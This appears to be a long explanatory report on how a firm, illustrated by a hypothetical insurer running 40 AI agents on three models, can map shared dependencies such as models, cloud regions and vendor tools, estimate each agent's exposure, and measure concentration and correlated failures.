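Even a careful customer can miss a dependency inside a supplier. AWS divides its service into regions so that a failure in one leaves the others running. But during the October outage, some customers of its Redshift database in every region could not run queries for about an hour and a half, because Redshift relied on a login service in Northern Virginia. A customer in Frankfurt had no reason to expect this dependency, which AWS calls a defect.

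AI providers also depend on suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity went down in the outage. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage November 18, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services. An insurer could have lost its agents in both outages without having a contract with AWS or Cloudflare.

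A more recent case raises the possibility that rival AI providers share a dependency. On the morning of 3 September 2026, the chatbots Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had trouble, and Claude's errors began at about the same time as Grok's. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed its data centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, but this does not establish that the two chatbots failed for the same reason.

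Anthropic attributed its outage to infrastructure problems and did not connect it with Memphis. OpenAI, whose trouble began about an hour later, blamed a routing error. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* points out that no provider had linked the incidents and that timing alone does not prove a common cause. It is reasonable to suspect that Grok and Claude failed because they shared a data centre. The only suggested link to ChatGPT is a guess by users on X, reported by ITPro, that people leaving the other two services overloaded it.

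The cause matters less to a firm that needed a backup that morning. eWeek calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. If the insurer's main model was Claude and its backup was Grok, its failover plan would probably have moved agents from one failing service to another.

### How often computers fail together

Famous outages are a poor guide to how common joint failure is, because people remember the large ones. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010), Google's engineers studied everyday breakdowns in the company's main storage systems over one year. A summary of the paper by the blogger muratbuffalo (2010) puts the sample at up to 7,000 machines.

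The engineers grouped nearly simultaneous failures into bursts, then checked whether the machines in each burst sat in the same rack, a cabinet whose machines usually share power and a network connection. A large fraction of failures came in bursts, and most of the large bursts were associated with problems in one rack or in several racks at once. The engineers concluded that the accuracy of an availability forecast depends critically on how well it accounts for the frequency and size of these joint failures.

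The method would suit a firm with good incident records. It could group its agents' failures by the date each agent acted and then look for a prompt template, tool or model version that the agents in each group share.

### Where the comparison breaks

Most of the failures crashed programs or kept pages from loading, so operators knew within minutes that something was wrong. An automatic test at Cloudflare detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, and Google's engineers were at work within two minutes. A faulty model keeps answering, so the fault can be harder to notice. Anthropic explained that when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in users' feedback.

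The nearest cloud equivalent happened to websites still on Cloudflare's old software. They showed no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. The fault was still easy to confirm once anyone looked, because every score was wrong in the same way.

A model's errors vary with the input. CrowdStrike could close its gap by testing each field of each pattern, and it has since added those tests. Nobody can list every case to test for a claims agent. It may handle burst pipes correctly and go wrong only when a claimant mentions a lawyer, and a test set without such a claim would miss the error. The same variation means that an estimate of how many of the 40 agents fail together would be too high if it were based on the cloud cases, where nearly everything that used the broken part failed.

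Customers can also do less about a problem in a rented model than about one in software they install. After the LiteLLM attack, a firm could check which version it had, compare the file with a published fingerprint and go back to an earlier release. Cloudflare ended its outage by restoring an older file. A customer that rents a model cannot inspect it, and can go back to an earlier version only if the provider still offers one.

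Google's plans after the outage include letting requests through when a policy check breaks down, and blocking them only when necessary. This is sensible for usage limits, where a missed check means some extra traffic, but it would be a poor design for the insurer's payment checker because payments would go out unchecked.

Going back to an earlier version also does not undo past decisions. Most of the harm from a website outage stops when the site comes back, but an agent's wrong payments and letters remain. Suppose each of the 40 agents handles 100 items a day and a fault makes them get 1% wrong. After 30 days, the agents have handled 120,000 items and got 1,200 wrong, but the insurer does not know which ones. At one minute per item, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

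## Mapping what each agent depends on

Before a firm can estimate what a fault would cost, it has to know which agents the fault would affect. It can find out by listing its agents, recording what each one depends on, and then checking, for each dependency, which agents would fail if it failed.

Until now, the insurer's 40 agents have all run on one model. Real firms usually use several, so from here on the insurer uses three. Model A runs 30 agents, of which 12 answer customers, 12 write code and 6 handle payments. Model B runs 6 agents that review documents, and Model C runs 4 that write reports. The insurer reaches Models A and B through one cloud region and Model C through another. The agent that pays small claims and the agent that checks those payments are both in the payment group, so they still share a model.

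### Finding the agents

No single record will list every agent, so the insurer has to combine several. Purchase records show which models and AI products the firm pays for, but they don't include agents that staff build inside a product the firm already has. People at the US defence department built more than 100,000 such agents on one portal.

Network logs show which of the firm's computers contact a model provider, and API logs record the individual requests that programs send to a model. Neither will show a model that a software vendor calls from its own servers.

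Identity systems hold the accounts and permissions of staff and programs, so they show what each agent can open if it has its own account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may act through an account that several people share or that has no specific owner. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records attribute its actions to the employee. The paper recommends giving every running copy of an agent a lasting ID tied to a named owner.

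A staff survey can find agents that the other sources miss. But people forget, and some won't admit to using unapproved tools. Many people who have set up an agent would not call it one, so it is better to ask what work AI does for them without them checking each step.

Comparing two of these sources gives a rough estimate of how many agents are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the logs list 32 agents and the survey lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The survey therefore includes three quarters of the agents in the logs. If it also includes three quarters of all the agents, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. The two lists together name 38, so about two are missing. The method assumes that being on one list does not change an agent's chance of being on the other. But small agents inside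 bought software tend to be missing from both, so the estimate will usually be too low.

The practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a firm needs an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The last item is easy to neglect, but an abandoned agent may still hold working passwords and belongs on the list until somebody cancels them.

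### What to record about each agent

The table lists the fields a firm needs to trace a fault, filled in for the agent that pays small claims. A *prompt template* is the set of standing instructions an agent receives with every task. A *gateway* is software that passes the agents' requests to the models.

| Field | Example entry | Use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims payments | Who can decide to switch the agent off |
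| Task | Pays approved small claims | Which work to redo |
| Business process served | Home and motor claims | Which customers to warn |
| Model and exact version | Model A, version of 14 September | Whether a faulty update reached the agent |
| Prompt template | Payments template, version 8 | Which other agents received the same edit |
| Tools | Bank transfers, email | What the agent could have done |
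| Data sources | Claims database, list of repair shops | Whether bad data misled it |
| Credentials | Its own account and keys | Which keys to replace after a theft |
| Gateway | The gateway for Models A and B | Whether a gateway fault explains the failure |
| Cloud region | The region for Models A and B | Whether a regional outage stops the agent |
| Checking model | Model A | Whether the check could fail too |
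| Fallback | None | What takes over |

If an agent calls its model by a general name that points to the newest version, the register's model field should record both that name and the dated version it currently points to. An entry with only the general name won't show when the model changes.

Several of these entries should have their own records. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) count the base model, prompt templates, tool definitions and searchable document collections as shared dependencies, and say each should be under version control and independently reviewed. (Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.) The insurer would then keep linked lists of agents and dependencies, so that when Model A changes, somebody can edit one record instead of thirty.

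The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* also wanted evidence that an agent can reach only the data and tools it needs and has not inherited a human user's broad permissions. It is also worth noting how to stop each agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 widely used agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that some business platforms offer no way to stop one agent without stopping all of them.

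### Sorting the agents into tiers

The insurer can't examine all 40 agents with equal care. Nagaraj and Lee propose sorting agents by autonomy, reversibility and what they call "blast radius". This last term is close to an agent's *reach*, which is the records, money and systems it could affect if it acted wrongly with all its permissions.

Autonomy is the number of steps an agent takes between human checks, and each step is another chance to go wrong. If each step independently carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, an agent that takes 10 steps between checks has about a 1% chance of at least one harmful action. With 200 steps, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Reversibility is how much of the harm the firm can undo. An agent that sends irrevocable payments with little review therefore belongs in a high tier.

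Nagaraj and Lee present this as a design and have not calibrated it on real incidents, so a firm has to choose its own scales. If it scores each factor from 1 to 3, the register should keep all three scores, because multiplying them into one number loses information. A coding agent might score 3 for autonomy, 1 for irreversibility (the firm can restore the old code) and 3 for reach. An agent that proposes large settlements for a manager to approve might score 1, 3 and 3. Both products are 9, but the coding agent needs a quick way to undo its changes, while the settlement agent needs a manager who actually reads the proposals.

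Shared dependencies also need tiers. The simplest rule is to give each one the tier of the riskiest agent that relies on it. Even a date-formatting tool would need at least as high a tier as the payment agents if they use it to decide whether a policy was in force.

### Tracing a fault through the links

Once the register is complete, the insurer can draw a grid with agents down the side and dependencies along the top, and mark each dependency that an agent needs. The number of marks in a column is the number of agents that a fault in that dependency could affect directly. A fault can also affect agents indirectly, because some dependencies rely on others. Models A and B both need their cloud region, for example, so the insurer has to follow these links until it finds no more agents.

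| Agents | Number | Model | Cloud region | Reached by a fault in Model A | Reached by an outage in the region for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 12 | A | Shared by A and B | 12 | 12 |
| Coding | 12 | A | Shared by A and B | 12 | 12 |
| Payments | 6 | A | Shared by A and B | 6 | 6 |
| Document review | 6 | B | Shared by A and B | 0 | 6 |
| Reporting | 4 | C | Separate | 0 | 0 |
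| Total | 40 | | | 30 | 36 |

Suppose an update to Model A makes it too ready to accept what people tell it. The update reaches 30 agents, or 75% of the total. The fault can directly affect at most these 30 agents, and it may affect fewer because not every task will trigger it.

When the region fails, 36 of the 40 agents (90%) stop, even though the agents run on three models. Running document review on Model B helps with wrong answers, but not with a regional outage. Only the four agents that write reports keep working, and they cannot pay claims or answer customers.

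The two traces differ because a dependency can either stop or keep running and give wrong results, so the insurer should go through the grid once for each case. In an outage, an agent stops if anything it needs stops, but a model with a fallback counts as stopped only when both models are unavailable. Reliability engineers draw this logic as a *fault tree*, with "and" and "or" at the branches. For wrong results, the fallback usually doesn't count, because the software gets no signal to switch to it.

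### Dependencies that a first map misses

The insurer's six document-review agents run on Model B, but they may use a vendor's tool to read handwritten forms. If the vendor built that tool on Model A, a fault in Model A can corrupt the text that all six agents receive, so the fault can affect 36 agents instead of 30. The insurer would not find this dependence in its own contracts or code.

Such overlaps are likely because three providers supply most of the models in use. Nine of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined let the customer choose among model providers. For those products, even the vendor's documents can't show which model is in use, so the insurer has to check its own settings.

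A fallback can also hide a dependency. If the insurer named Model B as the fallback for its payment agents, the fallback would work when Model A alone went down but fail in a regional outage, because both models depend on the same region. Model C would be a better fallback for regional outages, but the insurer would first have to test the payment agents on it. The register therefore needs to include the fallback's region and gateway as well as its name.

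The register's field for the checking model shows that the agent that checks payments runs on the same model as the agent that makes them. Reid and colleagues advise firms to audit which agents share a base model, tuning data or prompting strategy, especially where one model judges another's work. Moving the checker to Model B would remove only the shared base model. Both agents can still make the same mistake if they use the same template and it wrongly defines a valid invoice, or if they trust the same wrong entry in the claims database.

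Sharing a region matters much less for the checker than for a fallback. When the region fails, the payment agent and its checker stop together, and no unchecked payments go out. (This holds only while both are down. If the payment agent comes back first, the software must wait for the checker.)

### What existing registers cover

If the insurer operated in the European Union, it would already have to keep a register of technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the templates. They link each contract to a provider, one of 19 types of service, and the business function it supports. For critical or important functions, the firm also records:

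- the countries where the provider stores and processes data
- how heavily the function relies on the service
- how hard the provider would be to replace
- whether the firm has an exit plan and has identified an alternative provider

The register also ranks each company by its place in the supply chain. The vendor of the handwriting tool would have rank 1, the developer of Model A rank 2, and the cloud company that runs the model rank 3. The insurer needs to see this whole chain, but firms generally have to list outside subcontractors only when they underpin a critical or important function. If the insurer classes document review as less important, the chain in its register may end at the vendor.

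The templates describe contracts and have no fields for a model version, prompt template, tool or cloud region. Knowing the country isn't enough to identify the region, since one country can contain several. The firm must say whether it has identified an alternative provider but need not name it, and no field asks whether the alternative runs on the same cloud. An insurer could therefore truthfully answer "yes" even if its alternative would fail in the same outage. The regulation lets firms add their own information, so they could add the missing fields to the same register.

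Supervisors use these registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Officials said on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify later, but gave no timetable. If firms' registers list only the software vendor, supervisors may underestimate how much financial firms rely on the developers behind it. Business Quarter notes that financial firms must consider their dependence on a model developer even when they contract with another supplier.

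Software engineers use a *software bill of materials* to list a program's components and how they depend on each other. Such a list would have helped firms find Log4j. *AgentHub* (2025) explains that newer versions for AI also list models, datasets and configurations. The "model cards" that developers publish with their models are less useful here. Some mention related libraries or datasets, but nobody requires them to, and the entries follow no common format that a program could turn into a map.

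AI bills of materials still record the links between components poorly. *AgentFlow* (2026) compared several tools that generate them from code. One found 971 components, including agents, models and prompts, but no explicit links between them. Another produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, and no agents. A third found 141 components and 22 links, most of them between an agent and its model. *AgentFlow* presents a competing tool, which is a reason to look for this weakness, but the counts are specific enough to be useful. From a list without links, the insurer would know that it has a payment agent and uses Model A, but not that the agent runs on Model A.

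Even a complete bill of materials, which lists a program's components, would include little about which business process an agent serves or who owns it. DORA's register traces contracts only as far as business functions. The agent register has to join these two records, and the firm has to do most of that work.

### How a map goes wrong

A dependency map starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, and DORA's annual reporting gives an idea of the delay. FMA Liechtenstein's *Support page for the DORA information register (cut-off date December 31, 2025)* (2026) asked firms to submit their registers between 18 February and 18 March, so the information was seven to eleven weeks old when it arrived. That delay is acceptable for contracts, which change slowly, but a model version can change overnight. Nagaraj and Lee argue that such a change should prompt the firm to validate its agents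 again, and with an out-of-date register nobody knows that the validation is due.

Fixed templates and a legal duty to report do not guarantee accurate entries. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the European Banking Authority added an extra review in 2026 to address data quality problems, and firms might have to resubmit in April. The notice gives no error rate, so it shows only that the problems were large enough to justify the extra review.

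One remedy is to have software update the register as part of launching an agent. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a design for Amazon's agent platform in which every agent begins as a draft record listing its model, tools, owner and deployment path. Other users can find the agent only after it has passed its tests and been approved. This makes the record hard to skip for agents launched this way, but it doesn't cover outside services that employees buy with a company card.

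Reid and colleagues warn that a customer or supplier may use their own agent to talk to a firm. The insurer cannot register these outside agents, but it can mark which of its own agents deal with outsiders and so might be talking to an outside agent.

Vendors may also decline to say what is inside their products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. The insurer should expect some refusals too, although a paying customer has more leverage than researchers do, and the gaps concerned safety testing more than the identity of the model.

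If a vendor refuses to name the model behind its tool, the insurer should record the model as "unknown" and trace the fault twice. For example, if the handwriting tool's model is unknown, a fault in Model A reaches 30 agents if the tool uses a different model and 36 if it uses Model A. The insurer should report this range, since either figure alone would hide the uncertainty. The size of the range also shows which vendors to press for an answer, since an unknown in a tool that only one low-tier agent uses would hardly change the result.

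### Testing the map against traffic

To check the register, the insurer can take about three months of logs from its gateways and network and group the requests by account. For each account, it compares the model version, the address that received the requests and the tools the agent used with the register. An account without an entry may belong to an unregistered agent. An entry without any traffic may belong to an agent that has been retired, that rarely runs, or that reaches its model by a route the insurer doesn't log.

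The period the logs cover matters because agents run at different frequencies. An agent that runs one day each quarter has about a 1 in 13 chance of appearing in a given week's logs.

The comparison is much easier if the agents' software records the versions it uses as it runs. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent system for finding the causes of faults in large computer infrastructure. The system's registry stores the exact version of each tool and workflow used in an investigation. With records like these, the insurer could list every payment decision made with version 8 of a template, even after version 9 had replaced it.

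Logs can't verify every part of the map. If the 12 coding agents share one key, they appear in the logs as a single caller. A fallback that has never run leaves no traffic, and a vendor's calls to its own model provider never cross the insurer's network. A provider may also accept a request at one address and process it in another region. To check these dependencies, the insurer has to rely on contracts, direct questions and drills.

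A simple error rate can be misleading because some errors matter more than others. With 12 fields for each of 40 agents, the register has 480 entries, so five mistakes give an error rate of about 1%. If all five were in the owner field, they would slow the response to an incident without changing which agents it affected. But if the separate region listed for Model C turned out to be the one that serves Models A and B, that single correction would raise the number of agents known to be exposed to a regional outage from 36 to all 40.

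## Weighing each agent and measuring concentration

The insurer's map shows that a fault in Model A affects 30 agents, but it counts an agent that drafts reports the same as one that sends money. To estimate the possible loss, the insurer has to weight each agent, most naturally by its exposure, which is the loss it could cause before someone stops it.

### What goes into an agent's exposure

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank then fails to recover, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, they propose

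expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where blast radius corresponds to the agent's reach.

They build the probability from single steps. If each step has a chance h of doing harm (the *hazard*) and the agent takes T steps before a person checks its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

Here 1 − h is the chance that one step is harmless, and (1 − h)ᵀ is the chance that all T steps are. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.1%, going from 200 steps to 400 raises the chance of at least one harmful step from 18% to 33%. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the steps always less than doubles this chance, although they write that the increase is more than proportional. Their advice to count the steps between checks still holds.

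Severity is the size of the harm times the share that the firm fails to repair. That share depends on the chance that the firm detects the harm in time and the chance that it can then repair it.

Suppose one payment agent can send up to $2 million a day, and a fault in Model A causes it to send half of that to the wrong accounts. Staff notice two thirds of the misdirected money in time and get back three quarters of what they notice. They therefore recover half (2/3 × 3/4) of the misdirected $1 million, so the agent's exposure for one faulty day is $500,000.

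This exposure figure is what a faulty day would cost if it happened, and it leaves out the probability of one. A bad update to Model A can make 30 agents malfunction on the same day, so the insurer should estimate the chance of such an update once for the model, not separately for each agent.

The estimate of how much staff would notice must not rely on the checking agent, because it could fail along with the payment agent. If nobody noticed the wrong payments in time, the loss would be the full $1 million. A safe rule is to estimate each agent's exposure as if every other agent on its model had failed too.

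Reach should also include permissions that the agent never uses. Banks count part of an unused credit line as exposure, because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it. Nagaraj and Lee make the same argument about dormant permissions, which an attacker can use even if the agent never has.

### Why averages understate the harm

Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the risk if the factors get worse together. An attack can make all three worse at once by causing harmful actions, hiding them from the people who would detect them, and possibly giving the agent wider access. Bankers call a similar problem *wrong-way risk*, where a borrower owes most when it is least able to pay.

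Suppose that on nine days out of ten an agent has a 1% chance of a harmful action, which would destroy 20% of the $100,000 within its reach. The expected harm is $200 a day. On the tenth day it is under attack and each factor triples, to 3%, 60% and $300,000, so the expected harm is $5,400. The average over the ten days is $720 a day, but multiplying the averages of the three factors (1.2%, 24% and $120,000) gives only $346.

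The true figure is 2.1 times as high, which happens to match the ratio Nagaraj and Lee found in a simulation of 500,000 customer sessions. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average was $1,775. Attacks hit 3% of the sessions and accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

The ratio of 2.1 is not a general correction, because Nagaraj and Lee chose their inputs for illustration. In the ten-day example, the ratio would be nearly five if each factor rose fivefold instead of threefold. A firm can avoid the error by multiplying the factors separately for ordinary days and for attacks, then averaging the results.

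### Harm that does not fit in the dollar column

An agent can lose money, leak customer records and break a rule. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting leaked records into dollars, and that choosing one hides a value judgement in a constant. That seems a little too strong for an insurer, which routinely prices data breaches. It can estimate the fines, legal fees and compensation that a leak would cost, and these should be counted in dollars. But those are the firm's losses, which are separate from the harm to a customer whose medical file is now public.

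Some harm is also irreversible. The insurer can hold money in reserve against wrong payments, but no reserve can make a leaked file private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against such harm. They assume that a reviewer cannot stop the action before it happens, and they accept that their conclusion is weaker where a reviewer can. A separate column for irreversible harm is enough for the register.

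| Agents | Number | Loss per agent from one faulty day | Loss for the group | Customer records within reach | Harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 12 | $50,000 | $600,000 | 300,000 | Sending one customer's details to another |
| Coding | 12 | $100,000 | $1.2 million | None directly | Deleting data that has no backup |
| Payments | 6 | $500,000 | $3.0 million | 80,000 | Instant payments to closed accounts abroad |
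| Document review | 6 | $50,000 | $300,000 | 150,000, many of them medical | Disclosing a medical file |
| Reporting | 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | None | None |
| Total | 40 | | $5.2 million | | |

The document-review agents show why the extra columns matter. They account for 6% of the dollars, so a list sorted by dollars would put them near the bottom, but they read the firm's most sensitive records.

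The records column has no total because the groups' records overlap. All 12 customer service agents read the same 300,000 records, so the group can leak 300,000, not 3.6 million. Financial losses can overlap in the same way. Adding $500,000 for each of the six payment agents is right only if each has its own daily limit. If they shared one $2 million limit, the group could lose about $500,000 in a day under the same assumptions.

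Each loss should also be counted only once. If the payment agent sends a wrong payment and the checking agent passes it, the insurer loses the money once. The checking agent's $500,000 must therefore cover other losses, such as wrong payments that staff entered by hand.

### The insurer's faulty day

Of the $5.2 million total, $4.8 million rests on Model A. The payment agents are 15% of the agents and 58% of the exposure.

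Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The insurer can work out the payment figure from payment limits and past recoveries, and the customer service figure from the refunds those agents can promise. The coding figure is closer to a guess, because a flawed program can cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on where it runs.

These figures also cover only one day, and some faults take longer to find than others. If losses grow in proportion to time, and payment errors are found after one day but coding errors after five, the payment agents lose $3.0 million and the coding agents $6.0 million. An insurer that ranked its agents by daily loss alone would wrongly put the payment agents first.

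### The Herfindahl index

*Concentration* is the degree to which exposure rests on a few dependencies. Economists often measure it in markets with the *Herfindahl index*, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

H is 1 if one dependency carries everything and 1/n if n dependencies carry equal shares. The inverse, 1/H, is therefore the *effective number* of dependencies, meaning the number of dependencies with equal shares that would give the same H.

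The insurer can calculate the shares by counting agents or by adding up exposure. By count, Models A, B and C have shares of 75%, 15% and 10%, and the index is 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595. By exposure, Model A has 92%, and the index is 0.856.

| | By number of agents | By exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share on Model A | 75% | 92% |
| Share on Model B | 15% | 6% |
| Share on Model C | 10% | 2% |
| Herfindahl index over models | 0.595 | 0.856 |
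| Effective number of models | 1.68 | 1.17 |
| Share in the cloud region for Models A and B | 90% | 98% |
| Effective number of cloud regions | 1.22 | 1.04 |

The index of 0.856 means that two dollars picked at random from the insurer's exposure have about an 86% chance of depending on the same model.

The insurer pays for three models, but its exposure is about as concentrated as if it had 1.17. The loss estimates are rough, but this result changes little when they vary. If the payment agents' exposure were half the estimate, the total would fall to $3.7 million and the effective number of models would rise to 1.25. If it were double, the total would be $8.2 million and the effective number 1.10. The insurer can therefore be fairly sure that most of the cost of a faulty day would come from one model, even though it can't be sure of that cost to within a factor of two.

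The two cloud regions give even less protection than the three models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same pattern in the market, where a few firms supply the models and the infrastructure those models run on is even more concentrated.

The index works only if each agent belongs to exactly one category, such as one model or one region. It doesn't work for tools, because an agent may use five of them and the shares would add up to more than 100%. The insurer should instead list the exposure that depends on each tool.

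### What the market figures can tell a firm

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered business relationships between AI organisations from public documents and calculated the index from the number of relationships each company had. For AI models the index was 0.036, equivalent to about 28 equal companies, which is small given that the data on models included 1,204 companies. For computing and hardware it was 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies.

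They warn that weighting the companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. An earlier figure from Trout and colleagues, which puts three providers' share of agent deployments at over 80%, suggests how much more. Even if the three had equal shares, the index would be at least 0.21 and the effective number below five. The two estimates measure different things, but the gap between 28 and five is a good reason to check what any concentration figure includes.

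It is harder to say what value is too high. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a version of the index that runs up to 10,000. US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The use of AI models and cloud services scores below that, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. On the same scale, the insurer's exposure would score about 8,560.

But the 1,800 mark is a poor limit for a single firm. Five equal suppliers score 2,000, so the insurer would need at least six models to get below 1,800, and it would have to test its agents on all of them. The insurer also doesn't need to include chip packaging in its own index, because if a packaging plant closed, new chips would become scarce over the following months, but the agents would still be running the next day.

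### How the index can improve while the risk stays the same

Suppose the insurer launches new agents on Model C with a combined exposure of $2 million. The index over models falls from 0.856 to 0.53, even though a fault in Model A still costs $4.8 million and the total exposure has risen to $7.2 million. The index measures only how the insurer divides its exposure, so a risk committee should always see it next to the total exposure in dollars.

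The result also depends on what a firm counts as a separate model. Authorities told the Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, that when firms modify a supplier's model, some record it as the supplier's and others as their own. If the insurer adjusted a copy of Model A for its coding agents and listed it as a fourth model, the effective number would rise from 1.17 to 1.86, even though the copy would still have most of Model A's faults.

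Counting agents instead of exposure can lead the insurer to move the wrong ones. Moving ten customer service agents from Model A to Model B raises the effective number by count from 1.68 to 2.38, while moving the six payment agents raises it only to 2.17. By exposure, however, the effective number is higher after moving the payment agents (1.91) than after moving the customer service agents (1.41). Moving the payment agents also cuts the largest loss from a single model's fault from $4.8 million to $3.3 million, although that loss would now come from a fault in Model B. Neither move changes the 98% that depends on one cloud region.

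### Other measures of dependence

The index doesn't measure how much money the insurer could lose or how quickly it could recover. Besides concentration, the Financial Stability Board lists criticality (how much depends on a service) and substitutability (how easily a firm could replace it) as weaknesses. A firm can create its own measures of both.

| Measure | The insurer's figure | Decision it informs | How it can mislead |
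|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of models, by exposure | 1.17 | Which agents to move to another model | It can rise while the largest loss stays the same |
| Exposure on the largest dependency | $4.8 million on Model A, $5.1 million in its cloud region | How large a loss to prepare for | A stoppage and a wrong answer cost different amounts |
| Critical processes without a tested fallback | 3 of 5 | Which fallback to build or test next | The firm decides what counts as critical |
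| Time to switch | 9 working days for payments, 45 for all agents on Model A | How long staff must be able to do the work by hand | The clock starts only when somebody notices the fault |

The exposure on the largest dependency is the easiest of these measures to explain to a board. The $4.8 million is close to an upper limit for one day, since a fault in Model A may not harm all 30 of its agents. But the figure could be too low if the vendor's handwriting tool also runs on Model A. Adding the document-review agents would then raise it to $5.1 million.

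The insurer's figure for the cloud region is based on each agent's exposure from a day of wrong results, but a regional outage makes agents stop, so no wrong payments go out. The insurer therefore needs a second estimate of each agent's exposure, for a day's stoppage, and the customer service agents might well have the largest.

For the third measure, suppose the insurer counts five critical processes and has tested a fallback for two of them. Customer service can switch to Model B, and the reporting team can work by hand. The other three processes, or 60%, have no tested fallback. But the agents behind the two processes with fallbacks carry only $700,000 of the exposure, so 87% of it has no tested fallback. These percentages also depend on the type of fault. Model B is in the same region as Model A, so only the reporting team's fallback would work in a regional outage.

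The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities count the critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers. Authorities told the Board that criticality is hard to assess because it requires a deep understanding of how a firm uses AI. Surveys alone may not be enough to assess it. A firm is better placed than its supervisor to judge which of its processes are critical, but it has a motive to keep the list short, so the insurer could ask someone outside the business units to draw it up.

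The time to switch is based on the earlier assumptions that testing one agent on a new model takes one person three working days and that two people can test separate agents at the same time. Testing the six payment agents would take nine working days, and testing all 30 agents on Model A would take 45, or nine weeks. The order matters more than the total, because if the payment agents came last, the insurer would be paying claims by hand for nine weeks instead of two.

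A short switching time is valuable when a provider withdraws a model or goes out of business, but it does little against a fault that goes undetected. If nobody notices for a month that the model has become too lenient, cutting the switch from nine days to two reduces the loss only slightly.

### Several providers with a shared weakness

A firm that spreads its agents over several providers will score well on most of these measures, but researchers at the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group have questioned how much protection using several providers gives. *AI Resilience* (University of St. Gallen, 2026), the 23 November announcement of their report, warns that AI systems can seem independent and still share underlying weaknesses.

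*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a report that separates two ways for losses to spread. Concentration means that organisations rely on a common provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects many of them. Correlation means that systems with no common provider fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic. The Herfindahl index measures only concentration.

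Both could happen at the insurer. Models A and B share a cloud region, which is concentration. An example of correlation would be a claims agent on Model A and a document-review agent on Model B both accepting the same forged repair bill because the two developers trained their models on similar data. No dashboard would show a problem in that case.

The report also sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The first zone is for limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. The second is for risks with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once, such as the regional outage. The forged bill is closer to the third, which is for errors that are hard to understand and where it may be unclear who is liable. The fourth is for systemic risks whose scale hardly anyone could determine in advance.

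The report's evidence is expert opinion, drawn from interviews with 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, between July and September 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study gives a firm good reason to distrust a count of its providers, but it does not provide a number to use instead.

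The insurer can still calculate how much the missing number matters. Suppose it moves the payment agents to Model B, which raises the effective number of models from 1.17 to 1.91. That figure assumes the errors of Models A and B are unrelated. If the two models always failed on the same inputs, they would count as one model carrying 98% of the exposure, and the effective number would be 1.04. To find where the true figure lies between 1.04 and 1.91, the insurer would have to give both models the same cases and compare their mistakes.

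## Measuring how often agents fail together

Model A accounts for 92% of the insurer's exposure, but a fault in it may harm three of its 30 agents or all of them. Two firms with the same concentration can therefore have very different numbers of joint failures, so a firm also has to measure how strongly its agents' failures are correlated.

### Three measures

The *failure correlation* of two agents compares how often they fail together with how often they would do so by chance. If each agent fails with probability p, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives it as

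correlation = (P(both fail) − p²) ÷ (p × (1 − p)).

If two agents each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p² and the correlation is 0. If they always fail together, it is 1. In the opening example, the payment agent and its checker each failed in 1% of months and failed together in about 0.5%. Their correlation is (0.005 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.0099, or about 0.5.

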